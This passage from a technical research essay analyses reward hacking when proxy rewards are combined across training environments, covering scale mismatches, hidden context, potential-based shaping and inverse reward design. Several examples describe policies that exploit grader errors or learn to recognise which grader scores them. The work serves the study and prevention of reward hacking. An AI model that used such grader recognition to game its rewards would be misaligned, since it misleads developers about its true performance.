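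Other experiments compare jointly trained models with specialists. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four domains, separately and together. The jointly trained model did clearly worse than the specialists in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly worse in code. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), models trained on a mixture of mathematics and chat consistently did worse than the best specialists, whatever the proportions. Reweighting can strike the right balance between domains, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. Falling short of a specialist is weaker evidence than a decline, though, because a model can improve in every domain and still be worse than the specialist in each.

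*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found much less conflict. It used reinforcement learning to train a model of similar size on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use together. Scores rose on all nine benchmarks, and mathematics, coding and science helped one another. If the training rewards moved in the same way, this is the favorable case in which every proxy rises. Different scales do no harm when skills improve together. In the extreme case where two success rates are always equal, no inversions occur at any stakes.

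So interference depends on the model, the domains and the training method, and a developer can't assume either outcome in advance. Checking whether gradients conflict can't reliably replace measuring the returns. In a controlled study by Lin and colleagues, the gradients of two domains pointed in broadly the same direction in nine of 16 runs, but some of those runs still showed substantial damage after the next update.

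### The same problem with people's utilities

Economists ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to add up the well-being of different people. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) defended doing so with what became known as the aggregation theorem. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves) states the theorem for a fixed group of people choosing between lotteries. It assumes that each person's ranking and the overall ranking obey expected utility theory, and that the overall ranking favors any lottery that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. We can then write the overall ranking as a sum of individual utilities, provided that we choose the scale of each person's utility appropriately.

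The difficulty lies in the proviso. As Greaves notes, a person's ranking fixes their utility function only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. A certificate leaves the same two numbers open, the multiplier a_c and the constant b_c. Harsanyi (2008) explains in a later article, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, that we can't add utilities unless they are in the same units, but their zero points can differ. The common-scale condition is this same-units requirement applied to environments.

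Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, study the problem in reinforcement learning, where several people have different rewards in one shared environment and a single policy has to serve them all. Doubling one person's reward doesn't change which policy is best for that person, but it can change which policy is best for the sum. They therefore prefer voting methods, which rely only on how each person ranks the policies. The scales of the rewards matter even at the optimum, because everyone has to share one policy. They matter in much the same way for a model with limited capacity that is trained on many environments.

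The comparison is in one respect less troubling for a developer than for an economist. Many economists doubt that one person's gain can be measured against another's at all, whereas a developer is usually comparing outcomes by its own standards and can decide that a repaired bug is worth ten well-formatted tables. That judgment may be rough, but it is still meaningful. Harsanyi similarly argues that comparisons between people can easily be mistaken without being meaningless.

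Some designers may not want an exchange rate and may insist, for example, that no gain in helpfulness can justify any loss of safety. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning and concludes that no single reward function can express such a strict priority if at least two of the rewards are nontrivial and neither equivalent nor exact opposites. Adjusting the scales or the training weights can't enforce the priority either, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain in one environment always outweighs a small enough loss in another.

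## What changes when the policy cannot tell environments apart

Certificates for separate environments don't add up to a certificate for the mixture, but the reverse holds if the policy can change its behavior in one environment alone. Suppose a proxy is hackable in environment c, so some change of policy there raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the policy makes that change in c and behaves as before everywhere else, both returns of the mixture move in the same directions, scaled by p(c). The mixture then has an inversion too. A certificate for the mixture therefore implies one for every environment that has a positive probability. (This result and the examples and thresholds below are derivations.)

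The argument holds only if the policy can see the environment label and use it. If a small network ignores the label and treats two environments alike, it can't change its behavior in just one of them. The same is true if the context is hidden from the policy.

### Errors that cancel between environments

Suppose two environments are equally likely, and each consists of a single choice between actions a and b. In environment 1, the true reward is 1 for b, but the proxy reward is 1 for a. In environment 2, the true and proxy rewards are both 3 for a. All other rewards are 0. The proxy for environment 1 reverses the true ranking of any two policies that differ there.

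If the context is hidden, the policy has to choose a with the same probability t in both environments. Its returns in the mixture are

proxy: 0.5 × t + 0.5 × 3t = 2t

true: 0.5 × (1 − t) + 0.5 × 3t = 0.5 + t

Both increase with t, so the mixture is unhackable even though environment 1 is hackable. Always choosing a is the best policy under both rewards. But for someone who uses the system only in environment 1, it is the worst policy available, with a true return of 0.

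The certificate is still correct for the mixture because the policy has to do the same thing in both environments, and the right choice is worth three times as much in environment 2. But this depends on the weights. If environment 1 has probability p, the true return changes with t at a rate of 3 − 4p. When p exceeds 0.75, raising t lowers the true return but still raises the proxy return.

If the policy can see the context, it can choose b in environment 1 and a in environment 2, which has a proxy return of 1.5 and a true return of 2. Always choosing a has a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 1.5. This is an inversion, so the certificate no longer holds.

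A certificate is unusually easy to get when there are only two actions. The policies differ in a single number, t, so their visit counts lie on a line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that two nontrivial rewards on such a set are either equivalent or hackable. To get a certificate, environment 2 therefore only has to outweigh the error in environment 1.

With a third action that earns nothing in either environment, outweighing the error is no longer enough to prevent an inversion. Always choosing b has a true return of 0.5 and a proxy return of 0. Choosing a with probability 0.2 and the third action otherwise has a true return of 0.3 and a proxy return of 0.4, so the two returns rank these policies in opposite orders. To rule out inversions with three or more actions and nontrivial average rewards, the average proxy reward must be a positive multiple of the average true reward,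 plus a constant.

Errors meet this condition if they cancel exactly. Suppose a model answers questions in two equally likely environments, and in both a short answer is truly worth 2 points and a long one is worth 0. One grader adds 5 points for a long answer and the other subtracts 5. If the model can't tell which grader it has, a long answer earns 0 on average and a short one earns 2, the same as under the true reward.

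In longer tasks, cancellation also depends on the dynamics. If the environments have the same starting distribution and transition probabilities, and the policy gets no other clues about which environment it is in, it visits any given state equally often in each environment. The mixture is then an ordinary MDP with the average reward. If the dynamics differ, the policy may reach one grader's errors more often than the other's, so equal and opposite errors may not cancel.

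### An imperfect clue

Between a hidden and a visible context, there are clues of varying quality. Suppose that before choosing between a and b, the policy receives a signal that names the environment correctly with probability q, which is at least 0.5. Let u be the probability of choosing a when the signal names environment 1, and v the probability when it names environment 2. The policy then chooses a with probability qu + (1 − q)v in environment 1 and (1 − q)u + qv in environment 2. Its returns are

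proxy: (1.5 − q)u + (0.5 + q)v

true: 0.5 + (1.5 − 2q)u + (2q − 0.5)v

The two rewards avoid inversions over all values of u and v only if they trade u against v at the same rate. This requires (1.5 − q)(2q − 0.5) = (0.5 + q)(1.5 − 2q), which holds only at q = 0.5, where the signal is useless. Strict unhackability therefore fails for any q above 0.5.

For example, take q = 0.6. A policy that chooses action a 50% of the time when the signal indicates environment 2, and never otherwise, has a proxy return of 0.55 and a true return of 0.85. A second policy chooses action a 70% of the time when the signal indicates environment 1, and never otherwise. Its proxy return is higher, at 0.63, but its true return is lower, at 0.71.

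These policies are strange, and the damage is small when q is just above 0.5. A change that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by at most (6q − 3)/(2q + 1), which is about 0.03 at q = 0.51 and 1 at q = 1. The four deterministic policies have no inversions until q exceeds 0.75.

The proxy return always increases with u and v, so the proxy's best policy is to choose a whatever the signal. This policy also maximizes the true return until q reaches 0.75, where the true return stops increasing with u. The threshold is the same as before because, when the signal indicates environment 1, the policy faces a mixture in which that environment has probability q.

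When q is above 0.75, the best policy under the true reward chooses b if the signal indicates environment 1, and its true return is 2q. The best policy under the proxy still has a true return of 1.5, so the loss is 2q − 1.5, which reaches 0.5 when the signal is perfect (q = 1).

The certificate no longer holds, even though the rewards and environments haven't changed. The trained policy is no worse than before, but the signal now allows an improvement that the policy doesn't make.

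In the example with short and long answers, better recognition lowers the true return. When the signal indicates the grader that favors length, a long answer has an expected proxy reward of 5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5, which exceeds the 2 points for a short answer once q is above 0.7. Below that threshold, the policy that maximizes proxy return always gives short answers and has a true return of 2. Above it, the policy gives long answers half the time, and its true return drops to 1. Its proxy return rises smoothly from 2, so the training score doesn't change suddenly.

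Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found sudden drops in true reward in four of nine settings as they trained larger models. They also tested the effect of better observations in a simulated epidemic, where the policy adjusts social distancing rules and sees test results but not the true number of infections. The proxy reward counts infections and the severity of the rules, while the true reward also includes political cost. When they increased the rate of testing, the policy earned a similar proxy reward and a slightly lower true reward. This supports the idea that better observation can hurt, although the effect was small and they tested it in one environment rather than a mixture.

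Better recognition of the environment can remove a certificate but can't create one. A policy whose signal is right 90% of the time can imitate one whose signal is right 70% of the time by reversing its signal a quarter of the time, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Better recognition therefore only enlarges the policy set, so every existing inversion remains and new ones may appear.

A certificate for policies that see the context also covers policies that see it partly or not at all, but a certificate that assumes the context is hidden must be checked again whenever the policy gets better at recognizing the context. For example, a more capable language model may recognize its grader from details of the prompt that an earlier model overlooked.

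### When hiding the context causes the error

Hiding the context can turn a harmless difference in scale into a wrong decision, so hiding it is not always the right choice.

Suppose a help desk shows each visitor one of two notices. Sixty percent of visitors want the opening hours, and the notice listing them is worth 1 to each of these visitors. The other 40% own a recalled product, and the recall notice is worth 10 to each of them. The grader gives 1 point whenever a visitor sees the notice they need.

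If the system knows what each visitor needs, its best policy under the proxy is to show everyone the right notice. This policy is also best under the true reward, with a return of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6, even though the proxy doesn't meet the common-scale condition.

If the system can't tell the visitors apart, showing everyone the opening hours has a proxy return of 0.6 and a true return of 0.6. Showing everyone the recall notice has a proxy return of 0.4 and a true return of 4. The proxy's best policy is now badly wrong, even though the grader ranks the notices correctly for every visitor. The grader undervalues the recall notice by a factor of 10, but with these proxy returns, any factor above 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 would lead to the same mistake.

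This happens because different visitors need different notices. Ghosh and colleagues point out that if a single policy is optimal in every possible environment, the agent can follow it without knowing which environment it is in. In that case, a difference in scale wouldn't change the best policy either.

Better recognition helps here. Suppose a signal identifies a visitor's need correctly with probability q. Once q exceeds 0.6, the policy that maximizes the proxy shows the recall notice whenever the signal indicates that the visitor needs it. The true return jumps from 0.6 to about 2.76 and then grows as 4.6q. But it stays below 4, the return from showing everyone the recall notice, until q reaches about 0.87.

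*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar problem in reward models that learn from human comparisons. In its hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

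The reward model's input doesn't include who made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning then ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an option to an alternative. A preference counts equally whether the person cares a little or a lot, so the ranking doesn't reflect differences in stakes, much as in the help desk example.

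They also tested this problem on real data. Human raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness, but the reward model's input didn't include which standard applied. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at predicting the raters' helpfulness judgments, while the model trained on all the data matched them 68.2% of the time. Separating the data therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to combine the two standards.

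In this case the reward model, not the policy, lacks the context. Its reward therefore doesn't reflect the difference in stakes, and letting the policy see the context later doesn't fix that.

### Should a developer hide the context?

Free information can't make a decision-maker worse off by its own objective because, as Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) explain, the decision-maker can ignore any information that doesn't help. Telling environments apart more accurately therefore can't lower the best achievable proxy return, but the true return could still fall.

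The economics paper *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer* (Green, 1982) considers an agent who makes an observation and reports it, perhaps dishonestly, to a planner who has different goals and chooses the action. Giving the agent better information can make the planner worse off, but not if there are only two possible observations. The question-answering example also has two possible observations, yet better recognition halves the true return. This doesn't contradict Green, because the planner can ignore the agent's report, whereas a designer can't ignore what the policy has learned when the policy itself acts.

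*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a closer case, in which a sender decides what a receiver will learn and the receiver then acts in its own interest. A developer who chooses which clues to leave in a prompt is in a position similar to the sender's. The developer should hide the context from the question-answering model, because the policy already does what the developer wants, but should reveal it at the help desk.

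Sometimes partial information is better for the sender than full information or none. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a prosecutor wants a conviction, while the judge wants a just verdict and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without evidence, the judge always acquits. A complete investigation leads to a conviction 30% of the time. But the prosecutor can design an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, despite knowing how the investigation works.

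To use this method, a developer would have to know how the policy responds to each clue and how good those responses really are. A developer who knew that much could usually fix the graders instead, so hiding the context is at best a temporary measure.

Research on people also gives mixed support to secrecy. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) finds that keeping workers unsure which of two tasks will pay more can reduce gaming but exposes them to more risk. This result may not carry over to a policy that maximizes average return, because the workers are risk-averse and such a policy is not. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier work on the "price of opacity", which shows that an organization can sometimes classify people more accurately by publishing its rule than by keeping it secret.

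### Policies that look for clues

A developer can't always control what the policy finds out. A history-dependent policy can give up some reward to learn which environment it is in, like the caterpillar that leaves its weed to inspect a bush. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the increase in the best achievable expected return due to what the agent has learned. Since this value depends on the reward, the same information can have different values under the proxy and the true reward.

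Suppose a policy can learn its environment with certainty, but doing so lowers both returns equally. The table shows the most that this information can add to the return under each reward, before that reduction, assuming the policy then acts to maximize that reward.

| Example | Value under the proxy | Value under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| actions a and b | 0 | 0.5 |
| short and long answers | 1.5 | 0 |
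| help desk | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the question-answering example, the policy would accept a penalty of up to 1.5 to get information that leads it to give worse answers. With a penalty of 1, its proxy return would rise from 2 to 2.5, while its true return would fall from 2 to 0. Half of this fall comes from the long answers and half from the penalty.

At the help desk, a policy trained on the proxy wouldn't give up 0.5 of reward to learn what a visitor needs. It would show everyone the opening hours, for a true return of 0.6. Giving up the 0.5 and showing the right notice would have a true return of 4.1. In the example with actions a and b, the policy wouldn't give up any reward to learn which environment it is in, because it chooses a in both.

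A policy can also accumulate clues during an episode without giving up any reward. Suppose each clue in the question-answering example points to the correct grader 60% of the time, independently of the others. One clue isn't enough to change the policy's behavior, but if three clues all point to the grader that favors length, the probability of that grader rises to 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³), or about 0.77, which is above the threshold of 0.7. A policy that remembers three clues will therefore sometimes give a long answer. Its proxy return rises from 2 to 2.1, and its true return falls from 2 to 1.72. Longer episodes or better memory can invalidate a certificate even if the graders and prompts stay the same.

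## Reward designs meant to serve every environment

A reward function that was right in every environment would satisfy the common-scale condition and remove most of these problems, but such a reward is hard to find.

### Computing one reward for several environments

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a reward function can express. They consider only deterministic policies and define a task without mentioning rewards, for instance as a set of acceptable policies or as an ordering of policies from better to worse. A reward function realizes the task in an environment if the policies' returns agree with that set or ordering. For a set of acceptable policies, this normally means that those policies, and no others, are optimal.

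No reward can express some tasks, even in a single environment. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. Two policies do this, but any reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states, because the reward for an action can't depend on what the policy does in the other state.

When a suitable reward exists, linear programming can find it easily. A policy's return is the sum of rewards weighted by visit counts, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm collects these inequalities and solves them, requiring a minimum margin between policies that shouldn't tie. Without that margin, a reward of zero everywhere would be a solution.

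For any finite set of environments with the same states and actions, the algorithm solves all their inequalities together. In polynomial time, it finds one reward function that realizes the task in all of them, if one exists (Proposition 4.6). This requires that the rewards can take any value. If they can take only a few values, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem is NP-hard even for one environment, so probably no fast method solves it in general. Many code graders limit rewards in this way because they only pass or fail an attempt.

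Theorem 4.7 shows that such a reward may not exist, even if the task is realizable in each environment separately. We can picture the proof's example as an agent with two buttons that starts in a left or right room with equal probability. In the first environment, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room. In the second, the buttons' effects are swapped. The task is to press button 1 in the left room and button 2 in the right room.

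In the first environment, this policy takes the agent to the left room and keeps it there. A reward of 1 for each step in the left room and −1 for each step in the right room therefore makes it the best policy. In the second environment, the same policy takes the agent to the right room, so the rewards have to be reversed. The table shows the returns in both environments under the first reward, with a discount factor of 0.95 and one step before the agent enters a room. (The returns are derivations.)

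| Button in left room, button in right room | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (the task) | 18.05 | −18.05 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | −18.05 | 18.05 |

The reward that makes the acceptable policy best in the first environment makes it worst in the second. No other reward works either, because one environment requires the left room to be worth more and the other requires it to be worth less.

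This proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state. If they can also depend on the action, the example fails, because a reward of 1 for pressing the correct button in each room works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that depend on actions, and we can derive one.

Suppose a robot starts in either the attic or the bedroom, cleans or skips that room, and stops. The designer wants "always clean" to rank highest, "never clean" to rank lowest, and "clean only the attic" to tie with "clean only the bedroom". In a house where both rooms are equally likely, the tie requires equal rewards for cleaning them. In a house where the robot starts in the attic 80% of the time, the tie requires the bedroom's reward to be four times the attic's. Both conditions hold only if the rewards are zero, which makes cleaning no better than skipping.

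A designer with one true reward for all environments does not need to know precisely which one the agent will be in, because that reward already expresses the designer's ranking of policies in each environment. Abel and colleagues' conclusion that a designer must know this is therefore too strong. Their theorem matters for designers who think in terms of behavior and want the same ranking of policies everywhere, even where the policies have different effects.

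It also assumes that the reward function can't take the environment into account. In language-model training, each environment usually has its own grader, so each can get the reward it needs. If the context is hidden and all the rewards realize the same ordering of policies, that ordering also holds in the mixture, because a policy that does better in every environment does better on average. If the context is visible, a policy can follow one plan in the first environment and another in the second. The ordering doesn't rank such combinations, so the scales of the rewards decide between them. (This too is a derivation.)

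Another option is to use several reward functions at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a policy acceptable if its return under each reward reaches a set minimum. Two rewards can then express the task of choosing each action in exactly one state. One ensures that the policy chooses the second action often enough, and the other ensures that it doesn't choose it too often. In a single environment, this method can express any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. However, it may need one reward for each unacceptable policy.

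### Bonuses that cancel over an episode

A more modest approach is to start with a correct reward and allow only additions that can't change which policies are best. Designers often add bonuses when the true reward comes too rarely to learn from, for example a bonus for getting closer to a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the bonuses that are safe: the potential shaping described earlier. If Φ(s) is the number, or potential, that the designer gives state s, each step from s to s′ pays

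F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted payments add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials in the sum cancel. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the policy cannot affect. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that unless we know more about the environment, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number can make a suboptimal policy look best.

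Suppose that in the house with the stiff kitchen door, the discount factor is 0.9, the hall has a potential of −5, and the end of the episode has a potential of 0. A failed push earns a reward of 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5, and the action that ends the episode earns 5. A robot that sweeps at once gets 5. A robot that fails one push and then sweeps also gets 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. Even a robot that pushes forever in the locked house would get 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

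Separate shaping terms therefore combine safely. Suppose another designer gives the hall in the locked house a potential of −10, which adds 10 to every policy's return there. If the houses are equally likely, every policy gains 7.5 on average, whether or not the robot can tell them apart. Shaping thus meets the common-scale condition with a factor of 1, whereas separate rescaling can make the mixture hackable. (These results are derivations. They assume that training samples the environments in the proportions that count in the true return.)

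The policy should not see the shaping rewards, because they could reveal which house it is in. After a failed push, a reward of 0.5 would identify the first house and a reward of 1 would identify the second. A certificate that depends on errors cancelling could then fail.

The potential must be zero at the end of every episode, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose the hall has a potential of 0, but a clean kitchen still has a potential of 2 when the episode ends. Opening the door then pays an extra 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which raises the kitchen's value from 3 to 4.8. If the episode continued forever in the same state, each later step would pay −0.2, eventually cancelling the 1.8. Because the episode stops, the robot keeps the 1.8.

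### Potentials that depend on history

A potential over states can encourage a policy to go somewhere, but not to learn something. Lidayan and colleagues therefore define potentials over the states of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which include the history. If h_t is the history up to step t, and h_{t−1} is the same history without its last step, the bonus is

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}).

The potential φ can be any real-valued function of the history, such as the number of different places the policy has visited. A designer can usually convert an existing bonus for curiosity or progress by using the quantity it measures as the potential.

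Theorem 4.2 shows that if a bonus has this form, every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also Bayes-optimal without it, meaning that the policy has the highest possible average return over the mixture. The theorem also shows that the form is necessary, because any other bonus makes the wrong policy optimal in at least one problem.

Sufficiency again follows from telescoping, since the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount, −φ(h₀). To prove necessity, Lidayan and colleagues take a bonus that differs from the potential form by Δ at one step and build a small environment with two actions whose true returns differ by Δ/2. The bonus shifts the comparison by Δ in favor of the worse action, which ends up ahead by Δ/2.

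They tested the theorem on a mixture of two environments with a hidden context. A slot machine has two arms, one that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and one that pays 1 with probability 0.9, and a policy with memory gets 10 pulls without knowing which arm is better. Without a bonus, the policy switches arms too often at the start of training, and training corrects this slowly. A bonus for sticking with a successful arm might therefore speed up learning. They chose one that counts how often the policy has pulled the first arm that paid out.

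Across 10 random seeds, policies trained with the raw count as a bonus stuck with the first winner too often and never reached the best achievable return. Policies trained with the same count as a potential improved faster than those trained without a bonus and still reached the optimum.

We can see why the raw count fails. Each extra pull of the first winner raises the count by 1 at that step and every later one, while the better arm pays only 0.8 more per pull on average. Sticking with the first winner therefore has the higher proxy return even if the policy is certain that it has the worse arm. With the potential form, the count starts at zero and the experimenters set the potential to zero after the last pull, so the bonuses add up to zero for every policy. (This explanation is a derivation.)

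Theorem 4.3 covers ordinary reinforcement learning in a single environment, where the history spans all of training but the policy acts only on the current state. If the potential is bounded and never decreases, then for any ε > 0 there is a point in training after which any policy that maximizes the return with the bonus is within ε of the best true return. This is because a bounded potential that never decreases eventually almost stops rising, so no policy can gain much more from it. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length, though the designer can give any remaining bonuses when an episode ends early.

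One test used Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A direct bonus for distance from the valley floor led to policies that avoided the goal and kept collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential over states did no harm but didn't help. The greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, worked better as a potential because it doesn't penalize the car for rolling back to gain speed. With it, the car learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus.

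### What shaping can't fix

Theorem 4.2 concerns optimal policies. Its proof also shows that the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change, but it doesn't guarantee that training reaches the optimum. A bonus changes when rewards arrive, which can lead an imperfect learner to a different policy. The potentials also cancel only over a whole episode. If a policy maximizes only its next k steps, a potential is left over at the end, and Lidayan and colleagues show that this can lower the return over those steps by up to 2γᵏ times the largest potential. With a discount factor of 0.9, a ten-step horizon and potentials of up to 10, the bound is about 7.

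Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, including any mistakes in it. In Avalon-M1's interpreter task, a potential-based bonus would have changed every policy's return by the same amount, so the program that only printed "error" would still have scored higher than some real interpreters. The theorem covers bonuses added to a correct reward, but in this task the grader itself gave points for wrong work.

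### Treating each proxy as evidence

If the rewards themselves may be wrong, a system can treat them as evidence about what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the observation that designers usually adjust a reward until it produces good behavior in the environments they have in mind. The resulting proxy is informative about those environments but may mean little elsewhere. They model this as

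P(proxy | true reward, environment) ∝ exp(β × R),

where R is the true return of the behavior that the proxy produces in that environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In the main example, a designer writes a proxy reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. Any reward for lava would have led to the same behavior in the original environment, so the proxy provides no evidence about lava's true reward. A robot that took the proxy literally would drive straight through the lava. This robot instead samples several plausible true rewards and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward among them, which leads it around the lava.

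In simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground, a robot using this method reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate input for each type of terrain. The method also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per location and no lava detector. It did worse when the designer's reward used the output of a terrain classifier. That output is not a linear function of the measurements, so the method had to both find a linear reward that matched the resulting behavior and work out how uncertain that reward was. The method's caution also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even if it is valuable.

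Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, extend the idea to many environments. The designer writes a separate proxy for each environment, and the method looks for one true reward that explains them all:

P(true reward | proxies) ∝ P(true reward) × P(proxy 1 | true reward, environment 1) × P(proxy 2 | true reward, environment 2) × …

The robot then maximizes its expected return under this distribution, which for linear rewards is the same as using the average reward function.

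Suppose a robot has time to clean only one room. The first house has an attic and a bedroom, and its proxy makes the robot clean the bedroom. The second has a bedroom and a kitchen, and its proxy makes the robot clean the kitchen. The rooms are truly worth 1, 2 and 3 in some unknown order, all six orders are equally likely at first, and β is 2. If the designer has one proxy available for each room in a house, the formula gives a probability of about 96% that the kitchen is worth more than the attic, although neither house contains both. (This example is a derivation.)

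Ratner and colleagues compared this method with the usual practice of adjusting one reward until it works in every environment. In one study, 30 people designed rewards for five grid maps, and in another, 60 people did so for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. With separate rewards, participants needed 51.4% less time on average and found the process easier. In new environments, the combined reward's shortfall from the best possible return was 69.8% smaller on average.

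Separate design had the largest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two, the design problems were easy either way, and with all five, splitting up the work didn't simplify it. The sets ranged from three to nine environments, and separate design saved a significant amount of time only in sets of five. The experimenters also showed participants the behavior their rewards were supposed to produce, whereas a real designer has to work that out.

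Doubling all the rewards in one proxy changes the sum of the proxies, but it doesn't change the evidence this method uses, because the best behavior in that environment stays the same. However, the method can compare two outcomes only if an environment, or a chain of overlapping environments, connects them. In the example, the bedroom connects the attic to the kitchen. If one environment contains only coding tasks and another only slide decks, neither proxy involves a choice between the two, so their relative value depends mostly on the prior. (This is a derivation.) Evidence from separate environments therefore can't replace a decision about how much each kind of success is worth.

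The formula also assumes that the proxies are independent once we know the true reward. If one team copies the same flawed checklist into 147 graders, the method counts the mistake as 147 separate pieces of evidence and assigns a very high probability to a reward that contains it.

### Later work on conflicting proxies

Multiplying probabilities can fail even with two proxies. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, point out that when two proxies conflict because one rests on a false assumption, every candidate for the true reward fits at least one proxy badly. The formula still produces a distribution, but that distribution is probably meaningless.

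Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, combines behaviors instead. It simulates a policy for each proxy, mixes their behavior in random proportions, and finds a reward that explains each mixture. Under the true reward, optimizing any reward found this way does at least as well as optimizing the worse of the two proxies. This guarantee is weak, but it holds even if the designer doesn't know which proxy is wrong.

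The method can't recover from a mistake that both proxies share. In a simulated kitchen, one proxy strongly rewarded cake, the other strongly rewarded toast, and both slightly rewarded pasta. The inferred reward favored either cake or toast, so the agent turned its flour into dough, which made pasta impossible. With a variant that allows each feature's reward to be wrong separately, the agent kept its flour, but the variant was less decisive. These tests used two proxies in one small environment, and training a large model would require approximations.

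*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment. This assumption suits a rule written before anyone knows where it will apply, whereas inverse reward design suits a grader adjusted until it works in its own environment. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, all sufficiently correlated with the true reward, rather than trying to identify the true reward.

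## Graded guarantees and samples of environments

A strict certificate shows which of two policies is better but not by how much, so certificates from separate environments can't be combined. A bound on the distance between the proxy return and the true return still allows the proxy to rank two policies in the wrong order when their true returns are close, but such bounds can be added across environments.

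### Bounds on the error of the return

Suppose that, after we multiply every proxy by the same positive factor and add a constant b_c, the proxy return in environment c is within d_c of the true return for every policy:

|J̃_c(π) + b_c − J_c(π)| ≤ d_c.

Averaging over the mixture, the proxy return is then within

d = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

of the true return, up to a constant. (This is a derivation, as are the other results about mixtures below unless a paper is named.)

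The bound for environment c holds whatever the policy observes, because it covers every way of behaving there. A bound for memoryless policies also covers policies with memory. In a single environment, any policy has the same visit counts as the memoryless policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/x(s), where x stands for the visit counts.

Suppose a change of policy raises the mixture's proxy return by g. The error can change by at most 2d, the width of its range, so the change in true return is at least g − 2d. The true return can therefore fall by at most 2d − g, and it must rise if g is greater than 2d. For the same reason, the best policy under the proxy has a true return within 2d of the best achievable.

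In the undiscounted house, the proxy [1, 1, 0] leaves out the kitchen, which adds between 0 and 1 to the true return. Setting b_c to ½ gives d_c = ½. For a deterministic robot in one house, any increase in the proxy return is at least 1, so the largest hidden loss is 2 × ½ − 1 = 0, which is the certificate we already had. With 147 equally likely houses, d is still ½, but the proxy return can now rise by as little as 1/147. The bound then allows a loss of 146/147 per house, which is exactly what the robot loses when it gives up 147 kitchens for one attic.

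The bound also quantifies errors of scale. In the example with the two equally common kinds of task, successes are worth 1 and 10, but both graders give a reward of 1. The first grader has no error. The second understates the return by between 0 and 9, so its d_c is 4.5. The average d_c over the two kinds is therefore 2.25, and the largest hidden loss is just under 4.5. A model that always succeeds at the second kind of task and never at the first can get arbitrarily close to that loss by almost completely swapping its success rates.

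If the context is visible, a policy can push the error to its extreme in every environment at once, so no smaller d is enough. If the context is hidden, the errors may cancel partly or fully. For the graders that add or subtract 5 points for a long answer, each d_c is 2.5, but the mixture has no error when the model can't tell the graders apart.

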